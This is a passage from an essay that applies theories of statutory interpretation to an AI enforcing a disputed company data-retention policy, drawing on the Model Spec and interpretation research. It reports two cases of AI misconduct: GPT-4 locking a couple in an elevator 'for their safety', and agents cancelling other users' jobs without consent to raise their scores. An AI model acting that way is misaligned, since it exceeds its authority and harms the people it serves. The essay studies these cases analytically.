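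Goldsworthy would reply that such context matters only as evidence of what lawmakers had in mind. He notes that Scalia and Garner interpret the right to bear arms partly through the founders' knowledge that the Stuart kings had disarmed their opponents. But the public knew that history too, so it could have influenced how people at the time understood the words.

British and Australian judges also assume that general words in a statute do not take away fundamental rights. Sales bases this assumption on legislators' intentions, since they take such rights for granted, and he warns that without intention nothing would limit the judges who apply it. A follower of Waldron could instead base it on the fact that legislators know courts will read general words this way and can vote for clearer words if they want to restrict a right. She would still need to know which rights count as fundamental.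 Sales would look for evidence in constitutional tradition and political practice rather than in the judges' own opinions, and she could use his test without attributing any intention to Parliament.

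## AI that serves an organization built on compromise

Many company rules, like statutes, are compromises between people who want different things. Two departments can agree on a sentence because each expects to win the later argument about what it means. If the company then asks an AI system to carry out the rule, the AI has to act on wording whose meaning the company never settled.

Waldron's argument is about legislatures, so using it to advise an AI that works for a company is an inference, as is any claim about what Ekins or Collins and Tan would want such an AI to do. People who work on AI have written about whose instructions a model should follow and tested how consistently models interpret vague rules. Their work is relevant to this problem but was not intended to solve it.

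### A records policy with two readings

Suppose a company sells office printers, and its privacy and sales teams have argued for a year about how long to keep old customer records. The privacy team wanted to delete them after 12 months, while the sales team wanted to keep them for good because past customers sometimes buy again. The heads of the two teams sign a policy that customer records "are deleted after 24 months unless needed for a legitimate business purpose". The privacy team expects the exception to cover unpaid bills and lawsuits, but the sales team expects it to cover selling, since that is the company's business.

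The company puts an AI in charge of the customer database and gives it the policy. At the end of the month, 12,000 records are more than 24 months old, and the head of sales tells the AI to keep everything.

| Records older than 24 months | Number | Privacy expected | Sales expected | Ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer owes money or is suing | 300 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Customer's printer will soon wear out | 2,700 | Delete | Keep | Unclear |
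| Customer bought something once and never came back | 9,000 | Delete | Keep | Delete |

Selling printers is clearly a legitimate business purpose, so the difficult word is "needed". A salesperson could find some use for all 12,000 records, but people don't normally say they need something just because it might be useful. If "needed" had that meaning, the exception would cover every record and the deletion policy would have no effect. So the company should delete the 9,000 records. The 2,700 are harder to decide. Sales can't time an offer to these customers without knowing when they bought their printers, but it could advertise to everyone instead.

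The AI could obey the head of sales, infer what the company really wants, apply the ordinary meaning of the policy, or send the open question back to the people who adopted it.

### Obeying the head of sales

She is a senior manager and her instruction is clear. An AI that followed it would usually be doing its job.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. That is a sensible starting point when one person makes one request. But the printer company's policy is also an instruction, and two people signed it.

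The Spec has a chain of command for conflicting instructions. The letter and spirit of the higher-ranking instruction prevail, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If the printer company built its AI on an OpenAI model and wrote the policy into the AI's setup, the company is the developer and the head of sales is a user, so the AI should not keep all 12,000 records just because she asked.

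Waldron's argument leads to the same answer for a different reason. The head of sales was one of two people who signed the policy. If her reading prevails only because she is giving the orders, the other signature has no effect. The head of privacy could also log in an hour earlier next month and order the AI to delete everything, so the policy's meaning would depend on who gave the order first.

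The chain of command helps less with the 2,700 records, because ranking instructions determines which one takes priority but doesn't clarify what it means. Her order ranks below the policy, but on her reading of "needed" the two do not conflict. The letter and spirit of the policy don't help the AI much more, because the letter is unclear and the two people who signed it had different ideas of its spirit.

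She might also try to get around the policy, for example by asking the AI to copy the 9,000 records into a spreadsheet before deleting them from the database. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes a new provision that a model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Under that provision, the AI should refuse to copy the records. Waldron's reasoning also supports refusing, because "deleted" does not ordinarily mean "moved".

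### Inferring what the company wants

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI wants its models to grasp what people actually want rather than follow their words mechanically. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The goal of grasping what people want might seem to lead the AI to look for the company's real wishes behind the compromise.

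But the Spec also warns, in a line Mowshowitz quotes, against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. OpenAI wants models to take the same approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself.

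The warning matters even more when two people are responsible for an instruction. The person with the angry email may not yet know what she wants, and time to think may help her find out. But the heads of privacy and sales know exactly what they want and disagree, so an AI that states what the company really wants done with the 2,700 records has sided with one of them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A rule that its drafters disagreed about would be a better example.

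Ekins would ask what a reasonable single author would have meant by the policy. Such an author presumably wants the company to stop keeping data it doesn't need but to keep its records of who owes it money, so she would delete the 9,000 records. She might decide either way about the worn-out printers. An AI that tried to imagine her would have to fill in the rest of her views from its training, and neither head agreed to be bound by views that came from there.

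Collins and Tan would have the AI look at what the company has committed to through its own procedures. They point out that every member of a university could hold some political view without the university holding it, because the university holds only what its procedures have ratified. By the same reasoning, even if everyone in sales wants to keep the records, it doesn't follow that the company does. The AI should read the privacy notice on the website, the company's contracts and the plans its board has approved, and choose the reading that fits them best. If the company has promised customers in its privacy notice that it won't use old records for marketing, the 2,700 records should be deleted. If the board has approved a campaign to contact everyone whose printer is about to wear out, there is a good case for keeping them.

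This advice is useful, and a follower of Waldron could accept most of it, since she already reads a statute alongside other statutes. She would stop following it if the AI used the board's campaign to justify keeping the other 9,000 records too, because the policy's wording does not allow that.

A company is also more plausibly a group agent than a parliament. Much of the philosophy that Collins and Tan draw on is about corporations. Their theory ties intentions to action, and a company hires people, sells printers, checks whether it made money and changes its plans if it didn't, while a parliament passes laws and leaves most of the rest to others. A company also has a chief executive whose job includes noticing when two departments are working against each other, and Collins and Tan think a rational agent must sometimes move towards coherence. Waldron's claim that an assembly has no intention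 beyond its text is therefore much less plausible when applied to a company. If the board has approved a plan to sell 5,000 printers this year, and everyone's budget depends on it, it would be odd to deny that the company intends to sell them.

But an agent can have many intentions and still be undecided on a particular question. A man may intend to get fit without having decided whether to run or swim, and studying him more closely won't reveal a choice he hasn't made. The printer company is similarly undecided about the 2,700 records. It has goals and plans, but its procedure for setting data policy produced a sentence that both teams could sign because it left this point open. So even if companies have intentions of their own, the AI may find that this one has none about these records.

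### Applying the words as adopted

Waldron's argument most directly supports applying the ordinary meaning of the policy. The AI would keep the 300 records and delete the 9,000, whatever either team had hoped for. The head of sales may say that she would never have signed if she had known the result, but she knew the wording, and the head of privacy signed the same text.

An AI can follow this advice only if it can reliably tell what a rule ordinarily means. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They focused on Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Developers write a list of principles, and a model criticizes and revises its own answers in light of them. A model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle. Those choices are used to train the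 final system, so if models interpret the principles inconsistently, the inconsistency goes into the training.

The researchers reworded 56 of Anthropic's published principles as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They took conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots, and asked five open-source models whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This happened in over 85 percent of conversations for two rules, one about recognizing a right to equality and fair treatment and the other about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

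They measured how badly the models disagreed with a quantity called entropy. If a share *p* of the judges say that a response complies and the rest say it doesn't, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a split of four to one gives about 0.72 and a split of three to two about 0.97.

He and his colleagues then gave all five models the same strategy for interpreting a rule. They wrote twelve strategies, including a narrow one modelled on textualism, a broad one modelled on reading for purpose, and ten adapted from the canons that judges use. They tested these in 5,000 conversations on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy. Sharing a strategy usually reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few of the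 twelve did.

By default, the models tended to read rules broadly, but it is unclear what that would mean for the records policy, because a broad reading of the duty to delete favors the privacy team and a broad reading of the exception favors the sales team. The company would need to give its AI a more specific instruction, which the two teams could also argue about.

The five models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may agree with each other more often. More agreement would be welcome on the 9,000 records, where the words have a fairly clear meaning. It would prove less about the 2,700. If every model kept those records, the reason might only be a tendency they share from similar training, which the head of privacy never agreed to.

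### Rewriting the rule to make it clearer

The same researchers also tried changing the rules. One model stood in for twelve interpreters by following each of the twelve strategies in turn. A smaller model then reworded a rule repeatedly to make the interpreters agree. This worked well on all five rules they tried. In one case, the average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

The original version of that rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version required only that a response not promote or condone them. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions the researchers selected. But a chatbot that explains how Roman slave markets worked without condemning them complies with the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. If two groups had negotiated the original rule and one had insisted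 on active opposition, the revision would have removed the requirement that group had won.

He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can change a rule's meaning, and that more consistent judgments may not match what the rulemaker intended. A compromise may have no such intention behind it. An AI could make the records policy much clearer by changing "needed for a legitimate business purpose" to "needed to collect a debt or answer a legal claim". Models would then all give the same answer about the printers, but the privacy side would have got its way without persuading anyone. A model can usefully propose clearer wording, but on Waldron's reasoning the wording doesn't count until the two heads adopt it.

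A similar problem can arise when the public helps write the rules for an AI. In a project that He and colleagues describe, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a model and vote on each other's proposals. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Some proposals flatly contradicted each other, and the developers had to filter them. They then reworded the statements with enough support into the format the training method needed. The rewording may have been harmless, but by Waldron's standard the developers trained the model on a text that the participants had not voted on.

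He and his colleagues regret that writing rules for AI in this way leaves no equivalent of legislative history to help resolve ambiguities later. Waldron would regret this less than they do, and would be more interested in whether anyone asked the participants to approve the final wording.

### When the literal reading defeats everyone

Suppose the printer company's database also contains a list of people who have asked it never to call them again. Most of the entries are more than 24 months old, and no bill or lawsuit depends on them. An AI that applied the policy mechanically might conclude that nobody needed the list and delete it. Sales would then call those people. The head of privacy would be furious, and the head of sales would be unhappy too, because people who have asked a company not to call them rarely buy from it.

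Waldron's view does not require this blunder. Respecting customers' requests is a legitimate business purpose, the company needs the list to do it, and a competent reader would see that from the policy's own words. The case is harder if the policy has no exception and requires the company to delete all customer records after 24 months. The ordinary meaning of that rule covers the list, although neither team wanted to lose it. Ekins can easily explain why the AI should keep the list, because the people who wrote the policy shared a plan that did not include deleting it. Waldron has the same difficulty here as with a statute that refers to section 12 when it plainly means section 21.

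Reading a rule generously can go wrong too. He and colleagues had GPT-4 run an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, the model decided to lock them in for their own safety. It read "harm" broadly enough to include a risk outside the building, but gave little weight to the harm of imprisoning two people in an elevator.

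The couple wanted to get out, and a model could have learned this by asking them. The printer company's AI could likewise leave the do-not-call list alone and send both heads a short message about the problem. They would give the same answer within minutes, and the company could correct the policy. Whatever Waldron would have a judge do about section 12, an AI that can get a rule changed before acting has much less reason to apply it literally when everyone who adopted it would reject the result.

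### Sending the question back

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI models are closely analogous to judges. A judge looks for patterns in past cases, and a model relies on patterns in its training data. Both will face situations where more than one answer fits what came before. In Caputo's initial, simplified picture of judging, the judge chooses the best of these answers by thinking about justice, policy or principle. Caputo pairs Dworkin, who wanted judges to interpret the law through its underlying principles, with Constitutional AI. The essay also connects methods that use decided cases to guide a model with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy.

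Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement", which Caputo also discusses, for cases where people agree on a result but not on the reasons for it. For example, two judges might both acquit a defendant on different theories. The printer company's teams agreed on even less, because they shared only the wording of the exception and did not agree on the reason for it or on which records it would save.

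Comparing AI to a judge helps up to this point, but a judge has to decide the case in front of her and cannot ask Congress how to treat bartered guns. Most of the members who voted for the statute may have left. The AI can ask both heads this afternoon, before it deletes anything. The October Model Spec also favors asking. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

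Waldron's argument gives an AI a reason to ask when a policy's text doesn't settle a question, besides the risk of guessing wrong. Only the people with authority to make the policy are entitled to add to it. Even if the AI could predict perfectly what they would negotiate, it would be substituting its prediction for a decision they had not made.

The AI would keep the 300 records and tell the head of sales that the policy requires it to delete the 9,000. Since nobody can undo a deletion, it should first give her a few days to ask for a change in the policy. It would ask both heads about the 2,700. Leaving those records in use while it waits for an answer would favor sales, so the AI could block access to them until the heads decide, and set a date after which the question goes to their boss.

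The wording of the question also matters. "May I delete 2,700 sales leads?" and "May I keep 2,700 people's data past the limit?" are about the same records, and a busy manager might say no to both. By choosing which question to ask, the AI would then have some of the power of a committee chair who chooses the order of the votes. Sending both heads the same neutral question, along with each team's reading, would reduce that power but probably not remove it.

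An AI can also ask too many questions. If it sent 2,700 separately, the heads would soon approve them without reading them. It should ask once about the whole group and apply the answer to similar records later. If the heads decide to keep records of printers that will wear out within a year, the AI can reasonably treat records of scanners the same way, much as Caputo's judge extends a precedent. A salesperson who wants to keep the record of someone who once bought a box of paper would need a new decision from the heads.

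The more serious objection is that the two teams may have left the policy vague on purpose. He and colleagues note, as the congressional staff did, that vague drafting helps build consensus. If the AI sends the question back, it reopens the dispute that the vague wording had settled. The heads might fail to agree, and the company might end up with no policy.

That is a drawback, but if the AI decided for the teams, it would only hide their disagreement. A parliament that leaves a question open usually knows that a court will settle it in public and give reasons. The printer company has no court, and if its AI quietly settles the question every month, one team will be losing without knowing it. The company would do better to name someone in advance, such as its head lawyer, to decide unclear cases. The teams could then keep their vague sentence, and the AI could take unclear cases to that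 person. They could even give the AI the job, as long as both teams agreed and could see its decisions.

### Where a company differs from a parliament

Waldron's argument from equal respect is considerably weaker inside a company. Department heads are appointed, unlike elected representatives with one vote each, and the chief executive can overrule them both. The customers whose records are at stake had no say in the policy, so the AI cannot justify it to them by pointing to a fair vote. The customers have to rely on the law and on the company's promises to them.

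Suppose the chief executive tells the AI to keep everything. No single person could change a statute this way, but she may well have the power to change company policy on her own. The AI should check that she means to change it and knows that the two teams had agreed on something else. If so, and if the law allows it, the AI should follow the new rule and tell the head of privacy. Waldron's argument is about legislators who are equals, so it gives the AI no reason to defend the old compromise against someone with the authority to end it.

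Waldron's explanation of why texts matter is also weaker here, because it depends on lawmakers having little in common. Two managers who have worked on the same corridor for ten years are more like the friends planning a holiday. They may both have known that "business purpose" meant bills and lawsuits and never thought to write it down. The AI should take evidence of such an understanding more seriously than a judge would take a senator's speech, and it can ask the managers whether they had one.

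Often there is also no single text to apply. The policy might be in one folder and a training slide that reads "24 months, no exceptions" in another. There might also be an old email in which the head of sales explained that leads count as a business purpose, and the head of privacy replied with a thumbs-up. Legislatures have rules about what counts as enacting a text, but many companies never decide whether an informal reply like this can amend a policy. An AI can't follow an instruction to apply the adopted text until someone tells it which text that is.

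The argument from compromise holds up better because it does not depend on equal votes. The privacy department gave up its 12-month limit in return for a rule that deletes records by default, except those the company needs. If the AI counts useful records as needed, the sales department keeps the extra year and gets back most of what it traded away. That is unfair to the privacy department even if the head of sales outranks the head of privacy, since people of unequal rank can make a deal and expect each other to keep it. Once departments notice that the AI sides with whoever is giving it orders, they will also have less reason to sign agreements that don't spell out every detail.

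A defender of the company's management could reply that departments make such deals only to serve the company, which owes them nothing if a deal is bad for business. This is mostly right, and it explains why the chief executive may break the deal, but it doesn't entitle either department to break it by talking to the AI without the other.

### One AI for everyone, or one each

The company could also give each team its own AI and let the two negotiate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a related arrangement in 77 simulated scenarios. In each, several people had to share one of four things: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging software changes before a release. They compared a single AI agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

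Teams whose agents could message each other still did worse overall than the single agent in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, against 64 percent for the single agent. In the group orders, the single agent honored one user's particular request, such as having only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did. The agent placing a team's order had usually been sent the request, but it often placed the order before the message arrived. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, it honored the request in 73 percent of them, compared with about 45 percent when they reran the orders without the block.

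In the clinic, though, the Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95 percent of cases after the researchers gave every agent stricter instructions about booking urgent patients, compared with 84 percent for a single agent without those instructions.

Paliskara and colleagues chose settings in which users' requests competed but allowed useful compromises, and they had a measure of success for each setting. They did not test whether an agent can fairly read a rule whose authors disagree about it. Nobody could score the printer company's AI this way, because the two teams disagree about whether keeping the 2,700 records would be a success. One of the study's results also shows why a good score isn't enough. In the computing setting, some models' agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and the episodes in which this happened usually scored higher. An AI could likewise raise the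 printer company's profits by ignoring the head of privacy.

The study does give the printer company a reason to be careful with separate agents. If the privacy team's agent deleted the 2,700 records before reading a message from sales, nobody could recover them. A shared AI that receives instructions from both teams can at least take both into account. The company already has a shared AI, but so far only the head of sales has given it instructions.
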